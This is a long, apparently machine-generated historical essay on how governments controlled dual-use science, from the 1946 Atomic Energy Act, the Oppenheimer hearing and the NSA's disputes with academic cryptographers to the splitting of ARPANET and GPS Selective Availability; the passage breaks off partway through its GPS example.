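The third row is embarrassing for the scientists who opposed the May–Johnson bill. Garisto's *December 1945* (2021), a short history for the American Physical Society, cites the threat of a decade in prison as part of the bill's strict secrecy. The law passed in its place doubled the maximum sentence and added the death penalty.

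In February 1946, while McMahon's committee was working on the bill, news broke that a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed a spy ring. Groves told the senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the bomb project to Soviet agents. Largely because of these revelations, the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves also objected to the bill's weak security, the small role for the military, the full-time commissioners and the civilian custody of weapons. He thought more eminent people would serve if the work was part-time. Senator Arthur Vandenberg met some of the military's concerns with an amendment creating a committee of officers to advise the commission. His first wording gave the officers a say in anything they thought related to "the common defense and security", which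 could have covered nearly everything. After public protests he narrowed this to "military applications". The Senate passed the bill by voice vote and the House by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

### How the Act divided the work

On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb project's laboratories, factories, uranium and weapons. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), the President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act bars the commissioners from any other employment and exempts only one post, director of the Division of Military Application, from the usual ban on military officers holding civil office, though it never calls the commissioners civilians.

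The President appointed nine civilians to the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters and met at least four times a year. Oppenheimer was its first chairman, and Fermi and Conant were members.

The Military Liaison Committee had much stronger rights than the General Advisory Committee. The commission had to consult it on everything the committee itself considered related to military applications, including the making, use and storage of bombs. If the officers on the committee objected to a decision, for example because they thought sending most of the plutonium to university reactors would leave too little for weapons, they could take it to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. If either secretary agreed with them, he could take it to the President, "whose decision shall be final". The scientists on the General Advisory Committee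 had no right of appeal and could only repeat their advice if the commission ignored it.

Congress kept some control through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and all atomic legislation went through it. The committee dates its organisation to the day after Truman signed the Act, though it was not fully at work until 1947. Its members knew secrets that other legislators didn't, so the rest of Congress had little basis for contradicting them.

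The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was better for university researchers than the May–Johnson bill would have been. The Atomic Energy Commission had to support independent research and distribute enough fissionable material for it, in amounts too small for a bomb. A laboratory could own equipment that produced such material if the equipment could not make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. In July 1945 Conant had asked for a similar rule, a quantitative limit below which universities could work freely. It was a good rule because physicists could tell beforehand whether an experiment fell within the limit.

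### Secret from the start

The Act's rule on information had no such threshold. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission had decided was safe to publish. Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data does not need an official to classify it, and it need not come from the government. If a physicist who has never held a clearance works out a new bomb design at home, her notes are restricted data as soon as she writes them. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

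She would not be a criminal for having the idea. Disclosing it would be a crime only if she intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe the information would do so. But she might still say nothing out of caution, since she couldn't easily know what a prosecutor would think she had reason to believe. The commission could also ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law.

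Contractors and licensees could not give their staff access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on each person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had approved them. Because the commission approved access, it could also withdraw it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, restricted foreigners' access more tightly. It banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress found that effective international safeguards existed. The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946 failed to establish those safeguards. Britain and Canada had sent scientists to the bomb project under wartime agreements to share the results, but the new law cut them off. The Senate had never seen the main agreement, and Senator McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act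 if it had. Britain built its own bomb, and Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958.

### Who should hold the weapons

The armed forces began pressing for custody of the bombs within months. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, dates the emergence of the issue to the summer of 1947. Officers argued that people who might have to use a weapon at short notice should know it well, and that a handover in a crisis would waste time. The commission replied that its scientists still had to inspect and improve the bombs, and that custody was the main form civilian control took in practice.

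The dispute reached Truman roughly as the Act provided. In July 1948 James Forrestal, in the new post of Secretary of Defense, put the military's case to him. Royall, by then Secretary of the Army, accompanied Forrestal. Truman refused. Forrestal wrote in his diary that the President didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb.

Truman at first refused to give the military custody of atomic weapons, but in April 1951, during the Korean War, he had the commission transfer the nuclear cores of nine bombs to the air force. President Eisenhower transferred far more. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the nuclear command reference site The President and the Bomb, reports that the commission held almost the whole stockpile under Truman, and that the military held nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's time onward. The transfers required no change in the law,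 because the section that let Truman keep the weapons in civilian hands also let any President order the commission to deliver them.

Changes in bomb design also made civilian custody harder to maintain. In early bombs the nuclear core was a separate piece, so the air force could keep the casing and explosives at a base while the commission kept the core. By the late 1950s designers were sealing the core inside the weapon, so the commission could no longer hold it separately.

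The transfer of custody did not give officers the right to use the weapons. The President and the Bomb notes that the Act regulates physical access to the bombs, not their use. The President kept the authority to use them but could delegate it. In the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies if they couldn't reach him. Truman's worry about the lieutenant colonel was therefore reasonable, even though these commanders were much more senior. From 1962 President Kennedy had coded locks fitted to American weapons in Europe, so that the troops who held them couldn't fire them without a code from higher command. The locks provided some of the control that the commission's custody had provided, and were less of a hindrance in a crisis.

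### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected. Some scientists and officials then called for an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse and has no obvious upper limit on its power. The commission asked the General Advisory Committee for its opinion.

Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against the programme. They had both technical and moral objections. Nobody had a design that clearly worked, although the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. The programme would also use reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs, which the committee wanted more of. Six members wrote that the proposed bomb might become a weapon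 of genocide and that the country should never build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to ask other countries for a joint pledge not to develop it.

The commissioners also opposed the programme, by three votes to two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, supported it. McMahon, whose bill the scientists had supported, was among the weapon's most determined advocates. Some prominent physicists, including Teller and Ernest Lawrence, also lobbied for it, so the division was not simply between scientists and the military.

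Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. They met with him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his doubts, and Truman announced that day that work on the bomb would continue.

The procedure is hard to fault, since the advisers advised, the commission gave its view, and an elected President decided. The Act had confined the committee to "scientific and technical matters", so its argument about genocide fell outside its remit. The committee's technical and strategic judgments have a mixed record. Its doubts about the existing design were right, but in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before the committee met,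 so American restraint would probably not have prevented a Soviet one. The committee argued that a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs would deter a country that had the bigger weapon, but nobody can now test that claim.

The public hardly took part in the debate over the superbomb, which was secret until Senator Johnson, a sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, mentioned the weapon on television that November. Even then, the committee's members could not publish their report or explain to voters why they thought the weapon unnecessary. Four years earlier, scientists had defeated the May–Johnson bill, with its severe secrecy penalties, by talking to newspapers and senators, but the law passed in its place made it a serious risk to do the same about a weapon.

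### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission, with access to its secrets. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been the Joint Committee's chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to deny him access to secret information. In December the commission sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most of them concerned his Communist friends and relatives, which the army had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos, but the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

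A three-member board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, although it found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired. It cited his associations and "fundamental defects in his character", mainly the false story he had told wartime security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. It did not cite his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

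Oppenheimer had admitted telling the story, and the Act directed the commission to consider character and associations. Groves, who had chosen Oppenheimer for Los Alamos, testified that under his reading of the Act he would not clear him now. A person could have reached the commission's conclusion honestly. But the government had known nearly all of this for years while Oppenheimer held his clearance, and the main change was that he had made enemies over weapons policy. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman by then, was one of the two commissioners who had voted for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

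The Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance was unfair. The commission's lawyer used secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not read, and the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, the Secretary of Energy vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the commission had broken its own rules.

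The dissenting vote on each body came from its only scientist, the chemist Ward Evans on the board and the physicist Henry Smyth on the commission. But not all scientists sided with Oppenheimer. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands.

After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer could still do physics and publish freely outside the restricted field, and he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. But he could no longer advise the government on nuclear weapons, because he had no access to classified information about them. Other advisers must have noticed that an unpopular opinion could be included in the charges against someone.

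### A magazine article

Congress rewrote the Act in August 1954 to let private companies own and run reactors under licence. The new version kept the Joint Committee and still made it a crime to communicate, receive or disclose restricted data (U.S. Congress, 1954). In 1979 the government tried to apply the restricted data rule to a journalist.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had never held a security clearance, had put the design together from public documents, interviews and government-approved visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained restricted data, regardless of where he had got it, and asked a federal court to stop publication.

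Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive*. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry, but thought it might help a country with such an industry build the bomb sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, while a mistaken ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. This reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, because it compares a certain but moderate harm with an unlikely catastrophe without considering how unlikely the catastrophe is.

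The physicists disagreed again. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, supported the government, while several scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory near Chicago, supported the magazine. Erwin Knoll, its editor, declined to apply for a clearance, so the court did not let him read parts of the case against the magazine.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a programmer who had worked out much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's own ideas secret. The case shows that the government could use the rule to silence someone temporarily, but that doing so did little good once other people had worked out the same thing.

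### What civilian control was worth

Civilian control kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with the President, even after the armed forces held nearly all of them, and no general has used one on his own authority. Civilian control also gave university physicists money, isotopes and considerable freedom outside the restricted field, all of which might have been harder to get from a military administrator.

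Civilian control did not give scientists much power. Of the first five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, only Robert Bacher was a scientist, and the others came from public administration, business and journalism. The commission also did not always stand up to the military. In the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, complained to the chairman, David Lilienthal, about the commission's leadership. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he thought it was reluctant to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

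A right of appeal like the military's might not have helped the scientists much. In 1949 a majority of the commission sided with them, and its chairman took their doubts to Truman in person. They had more influence in the autumn of 1945, when they held no official position but could publicly criticize a bill.

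## Academic cryptography and the National Security Agency, 1975–2000

In the mid-1970s, American university researchers began to publish on codes, a subject the government had kept almost to itself since the Second World War. Unlike the atomic scientists, they had never worked on a secret project. They had no clearances to withdraw and had signed no secrecy agreements, so the government had to find other ways to control what they published. Most of the attempts came from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose job then was to read foreign governments' messages and stop others from reading America's. The NSA now also evaluates AI models' hacking skill.

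### A secret agreed in public

Until 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. An embassy could do this, but a bank couldn't do it for a million customers. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two strangers could agree on a key even while an eavesdropper listened to everything they sent.

Suppose Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the sixth power, divides by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15. Bob secretly picks 7, does the same and sends back 11. Alice then raises 11 to the sixth power and Bob raises 15 to the seventh. When they divide by 17, both get a remainder of 8, which is their key. An eavesdropper would see 3, 17, 15 and 11 but neither of the secret numbers. With numbers this small she could try every possibility, but with numbers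 hundreds of digits long nobody has published a practical way to find the key on an ordinary computer.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, a system in which each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them. *Scientific American* described it that August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

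The NSA relies on foreign governments using codes it can break, so it would lose some intelligence if a foreign ministry could copy a strong code out of a journal. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes an internal NSA history, which records that the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified", although it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. British government mathematicians had found the same ideas a few years earlier, and Britain kept the discovery secret until 1997.

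### Export law, patents and grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing such work might break arms export rules, which covered technical data about encryption devices. The maximum penalty was a $100,000 fine and two years in prison. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered where he worked.

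Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought that publication was legal. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that the university would defend him in court but couldn't go to jail for him. Schwartz advised Hellman's graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig not to present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On 10 October the two students stood on the stage at Cornell while Hellman spoke for them, and no one was prosecuted.

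The Senate's intelligence committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the President's science adviser that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to restrain private researchers from publishing on cryptography. Pierce (1984) points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that this opinion was internal and not binding. The rules therefore remained in effect, and cautious university lawyers still had to worry about them.

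The government had stronger legal authority when a researcher applied for a patent. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to tell nobody except federal agents how it worked, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to issue such an order whenever the head of a defence agency asked for one. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified, although thousands were in force.

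Davida and his university protested, newspapers took up the story, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because middle managers had requested it for material already in print. He had personally approved a second order, on a cheap voice scrambler that engineers in Seattle wanted to sell. His reviewers had disagreed about it, and he thought national security should prevail in doubtful cases. The government lifted that order in October, also after public protest. Secrecy orders applied only to inventors who sought patents, so Davida could have described his device in a journal without asking anyone.

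The NSA's third means of influence was research funding. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's academic research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The two agencies understood the agreement differently from the start. The NSA's letter referred to "considering the security implications" of applications, but John Pasta, the NSF official who had made the agreement, told his superiors that he had not agreed to that. Inman said in January 1979 that the NSA commented only on technical merit.

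In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the probable results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and he suggested that the NSA fund the work instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results or cut off his funds. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". The NSF funded him that December on condition that he report anything that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated different terms before Rivest got his grant in 1981.

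Pierce writes that the NSA had gained control of the NSF's spending on cryptography. That seems too strong, since the NSF funded both men against the agency's wishes. But the agency wanted to do more than give technical advice. In its own history, it complains that it had let through an earlier grant to Rivest, which helped pay for RSA, because his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

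The agency had more success with technical standards. It tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, intended for banks and other businesses, from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so a 56-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values as a 64-bit one. Inman told an audience in 1979 that the charge of tampering to weaken the standard was "totally false", which is hard to reconcile with the compromise on key length.

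### What Inman wanted, and the reply

Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director in October 1978, and made his case more fully in a speech three months later. He argued that the agency could read some foreign codes, and that if American academics independently found and published the same weaknesses, the foreigners would fix them. He also worried that public research might expose the principles behind American codes. This was a reasonable concern because codes stay in service for decades. In the early 1980s, the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, and some equipment still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War.

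Inman first wanted powers like those the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear data, which are secret from the moment they are created. By the time of the speech, he had added limits that made his terms fairer than atomic energy law. Restrictions would cover only a "central core" of critical information, the government would bear the burden of proof, a court would review the restrictions, and anyone who lost money would receive compensation. According to the NSA's history, the bill he had in mind was "dead on arrival" in Congress because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control over trade or universities.

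Hellman had set out the academics' reply in his 1977 memorandum to Schwartz. He conceded that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful against Germany and Japan. But businesses had since begun to keep and send valuable information by computer, and he argued that weak commercial codes threatened national security by leaving companies open to theft and surveillance. He had also tried to avoid the NSA's sensitive areas, but its staff wouldn't tell him what they were. Davida and David Kahn, a historian of codes, told Congress that there should be no limits on studying cryptography.

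Inman couldn't show outsiders the evidence for his position without revealing which codes the agency had broken, so they could only take his word for it or disregard it. Hellman's claim about commerce was much easier to check, and Inman did so himself by visiting California, where he found the researchers working on a problem his agency had hardly considered. The visit seems to have made him more willing to negotiate, although he didn't give up the idea of review.

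### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF funding. Its nine members, who included Davida, were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the members never sought security clearances. They accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis, but rejected a compulsory system partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency really needed.

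In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed a trial of voluntary prepublication review. After consulting the professional societies, the NSA would announce which topics concerned it and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals would be free to ignore both the agency and the committee.

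Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to actual code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. His fear of compulsion was reasonable, since Pierce reports that the agency threatened to enforce restrictive laws when it thought too few people were cooperating.

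The sources disagree about how many researchers took part in the scheme. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982. The agency raised concerns about two of them, and everybody was satisfied with both outcomes. Pierce, relying on a book published in 1982, says researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Wallerstein's count is better evidence. American cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 in under two years was a good share of them. Some of these authors may not have changed their habits much, because MIT already sent the NSA all its cryptography papers when it sent them to other experts for comment. A count of submissions also can't show how many people avoided a topic to escape the agency's attention.

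The scheme lasted about a decade. The field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another, and the NSA employed people who could understand their papers. Complying was little burden for an author, since the journal's referees were reading the manuscript anyway and the agency almost never asked for anything. Refusing might have encouraged Congress to pass a law. The arrangement suited the agency less well. Its officials worried about a "blockbuster" paper, one so important that sending it to referees would already do the damage, and a voluntary system could not stop one.

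In 1989 Merkle, who was working at Xerox, wrote a paper on two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that voluntary review eventually "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so rapidly. As companies took up the subject, more and more authors had no history with the agency and no reason to comply with its requests.

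### Classify it or leave it alone

Cryptography was one of several fields in which officials were trying to restrict unclassified research. In 1982 the government used export rules to force more than a hundred papers out of an optics conference in San Diego. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported that the Soviet Union was getting a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) summarises the panel's main conclusion, that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the country it was meant to protect.

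The Corson report left most university work free of restrictions and accepted classification where secrecy was clearly necessary. In a narrow grey area between the two, a research contract might require the author to show officials a manuscript before publishing it. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, did not adopt the grey area. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university, the government must classify it. Otherwise the government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

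Suppose the university laboratory that used Plover to find a fault in pump controllers did so on a federal grant. The military command can ask an authorized official to classify the result. If the official refuses, the command can't tell the laboratory that its paper is unclassified but too sensitive to print. It can still look for a statute that applies, such as export law, which is the directive's main weakness. If the laboratory used its own money, the directive doesn't apply, and the classification system generally doesn't either, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

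The directive still stands in 2026. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), published in March, calls it "still-current", and COGR, an association of research universities, reported in September 2025 that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its commitment to the directive. But the government has become much stricter about who does the research and with whom. In January 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who was then negotiating with Anthropic, announced new measures against foreign influence in research the Pentagon funds. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, praises open research but calls for automated vetting of proposals, monitoring of funded projects where appropriate, and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities. The same month the Pentagon gave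 30 universities until the 31st to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran or risk losing federal money, according to *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the physics organisation AIP.

A professor with federal funding can therefore still publish unclassified results, but may lose the grant because of a co-author. It is debatable whether that restricts the "conduct" of research, and some of the newer rules rest on statutes, which the directive exempts. A President could also revoke the directive by signing an order, since Congress never made it law.

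### A telephone with a spare key

By the early 1990s the government had largely stopped trying to control papers and was concentrating on products. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what became known as the Clipper chip, for telephones. ACM (1994), a report from the computing society of that name, quotes its description as "a voluntary program" that would improve privacy while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". Users would get strong encryption, and the government would hold a spare key to every telephone, an arrangement called key escrow. It worked like this:

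1. Technicians give each chip a serial number and a permanent key of its own. They split a copy of the key into two parts, one for a standards agency in the Commerce Department and one for an office in the Treasury. Neither part is any use alone.
2. When two people make a secure call, their telephones agree on a temporary key. The chips use it to scramble the speech with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA.
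3. Each chip also sends a short packet for the police. It holds the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key, together with the serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a number for detecting errors or tampering). The chip locks the whole packet with a "family key" common to all the chips.
4. The receiving chip tests the checksum and refuses to decrypt the call if it is wrong.
5. Police with authority for a wiretap record the call, open the packet with the family key and read the serial number. The two agencies send them the parts of that chip's permanent key, which they combine to unlock the temporary key and listen.

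In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the encryption without the escrow. A random packet had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the 16-bit checksum test. Blaze tried random packets on a prototype card that used the same escrow system for computer data. He could test about 26 a second, so finding an acceptable one took about 42 minutes on average. The receiving device would then work normally, but police who opened the packet would find nonsense.

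Blaze's finding didn't expose anybody's conversations, because he hadn't broken Skipjack. Few people would wait 42 minutes to make a telephone call, though the delay mattered less for e-mail or stored files. The finding did more damage to confidence in the NSA, because an outsider had found a basic flaw in a system the agency had designed in secret.

Clipper would probably have failed even without him. Criminals could buy other encryption products, and foreign companies did not want the US government to hold keys that could decrypt their calls. Because the Skipjack algorithm was secret, most customers had to trust that it was strong. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones, and by 1996 the programme was effectively over.

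### Code as speech

Export licences worked better for a while. During most of the 1990s, American companies couldn't easily export mass-market software with encryption keys longer than 40 bits. Many didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so the rule also weakened encryption within the United States, where no statute restricted it. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using computers at his institute and nearby universities.

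In 1994, under these rules, the State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a textbook with the source code of several ciphers printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition, so he needed a licence to post the code on the internet, where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995, in a case usually called *Bernstein v. United States*. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech. She then held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because it lacked deadlines for decisions and prompt court review. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers had made much the same point about academic papers.

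A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with her in May 1999, by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and anyone could post freely available source code online by notifying the government. Exports to a few hostile countries remained banned. A court eventually dismissed the rest of Bernstein's case, so the case set no binding precedent on appeal, though the risk of losing probably helped persuade the government to relax the rules.

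Business pressure probably mattered more. Foreign programmers had read the same journals as American ones, and foreign firms were selling strong encryption that American firms couldn't. The export rules cost American companies sales without keeping the method from anybody. A government that had read Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb still needed reactors and factories to build one, but somebody who had read the RSA paper needed only a computer and some time, so the NSA had no later stage at which to step in.

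By Inman's account, the agency lost less than it had expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the academics' ideas had spread much more slowly than he had predicted, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected. Strong systems went on sale, but few buyers other than governments wanted them: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Outsiders can't check his account because the record of which messages the agency could read is still mostly secret. Inman also said that if he could make the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' information as well as the government's.

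## Networks that civilians and armed forces share (ARPANET, GPS and Starlink)

A network is easier to divide than a published method of encryption because it needs an operator, who can decide what each user gets. Scientists, businesses and armed forces have shared three such systems. The ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, was split into two networks. The Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellites that let a receiver work out its location, provided a signal to everybody, but its operator deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by the private company SpaceX, and in late 2026 nobody would acknowledge having decided what its military users could do.

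### One network becomes two

ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the ARPANET with four computers in 1969 so that researchers could use one another's machines remotely. Some of its builders came to expect that history would rank their work with the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet*. By 1975 people relied on the network every day. The Defense Communications Agency (DCA), which handled the armed forces' communications, took it over because running a daily service was not a research agency's job.

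Researchers were used to openness. MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, for example, let strangers log in to its computers as guests. The Defense Communications Agency (DCA) was responsible for a military network and wanted to know who was using it, particularly once home computers and modems made it easy for outsiders to dial in. Researchers who need permission to try an unusual program will try fewer of them, but military units used the same lines, and a failed experiment could delay their traffic.

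The ARPANET was open only to universities and companies with Defense Department contracts. Most computer science departments had to wait for CSNET, a separate network that began in 1981 with money from the National Science Foundation.

On 30 March 1983 the Defense Communications Agency wrote to the services and agencies on the ARPANET that it was setting up MILNET, a network for unclassified military traffic, according to its *DoD Network Newsletter No. 23* (1983). At noon on 4 October Colonel Heidi Heiden, who managed the programme, typed the command that divided the network. This date comes from *Fortieth Anniversary of an Internet Milestone* (2023) by NetForecast, whose founder was one of the engineers there that day. *The ARPANET and the DARPA Internet* gives 1984 instead, perhaps because the rewiring took longer. MILNET took 68 of the 113 nodes, the computers that switched the traffic.

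A few gateways, computers attached to both networks, still joined them. If a professor on the ARPANET e-mailed an officer on the other network, a gateway forwarded the message. Whoever controlled the gateway could set it to pass everything, only e-mail, or nothing. Engineers called the gateways "mail bridges" because the military wanted to be able to restrict them to e-mail.

The armed forces gained a network that they could close to outsiders and expand as they liked, and they soon planned for more than 250 nodes. However, they now had to run two networks, and their own scientists could reach university colleagues only through a few limited gateways. The researchers could experiment without the risk of disrupting military orders, but they lost more than half of the network and came to depend on gateways that the DCA could shut.

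It shut the gateways in November 1988, when a program released by Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, was copying itself across thousands of computers. The program spread partly through a fault in common e-mail software, so allowing only e-mail through the gateways would not have kept it out.

The researchers had their own network, but the DCA still operated both halves. The researchers remained on a military-run network until they moved to networks funded by the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon closed the ARPANET in 1990.

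### A deliberate error

A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, and it can work out its own position from four such distances. The Pentagon built the system and offered two grades of service. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), receivers authorised to decrypt a coded signal got the Precise Positioning Service, and all others got the standard service.

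Early tests showed that civilian receivers worked much better than the designers had expected, and the Pentagon feared that an enemy would aim weapons with them. In 1990 it introduced Selective Availability, a deliberate error in the civilian signal that authorised military receivers could remove. The satellites' clocks were off by a small, changing amount, according to *Selective availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, a blog post by the test-equipment maker Spirent. The signal travels 100 metres in a third of a millionth of a second, so a tiny clock error could show a ship on the wrong side of a harbour channel.

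Within months the Pentagon switched the error off and kept it off until July 1991, after the Gulf War. The army had too few military receivers and had bought civilian ones for its troops, so the error would mainly have misled American soldiers.

Surveyors, scientists and civil agencies soon found a way round it. The method, differential correction, needs no secret key. It relies on the fact that a wrong satellite clock misleads every receiver nearby by the same amount:

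1. Engineers put a receiver at a lighthouse whose position they have surveyed exactly. They can calculate that it is 21,000,000 metres from a certain satellite.
2. The receiver measures 21,000,060 metres. The lighthouse therefore broadcasts a correction for that satellite of minus 60 metres.
3. A ship 40 kilometres away measures its own distance from the satellite as 21,013,062 metres. It subtracts 60 and gets 21,013,002.
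4. If the true distance is 21,013,000 metres, the ship's error has fallen from 62 metres to 2. The atmosphere and the receiver itself account for what is left. The ship does the same for each satellite and then calculates its position.

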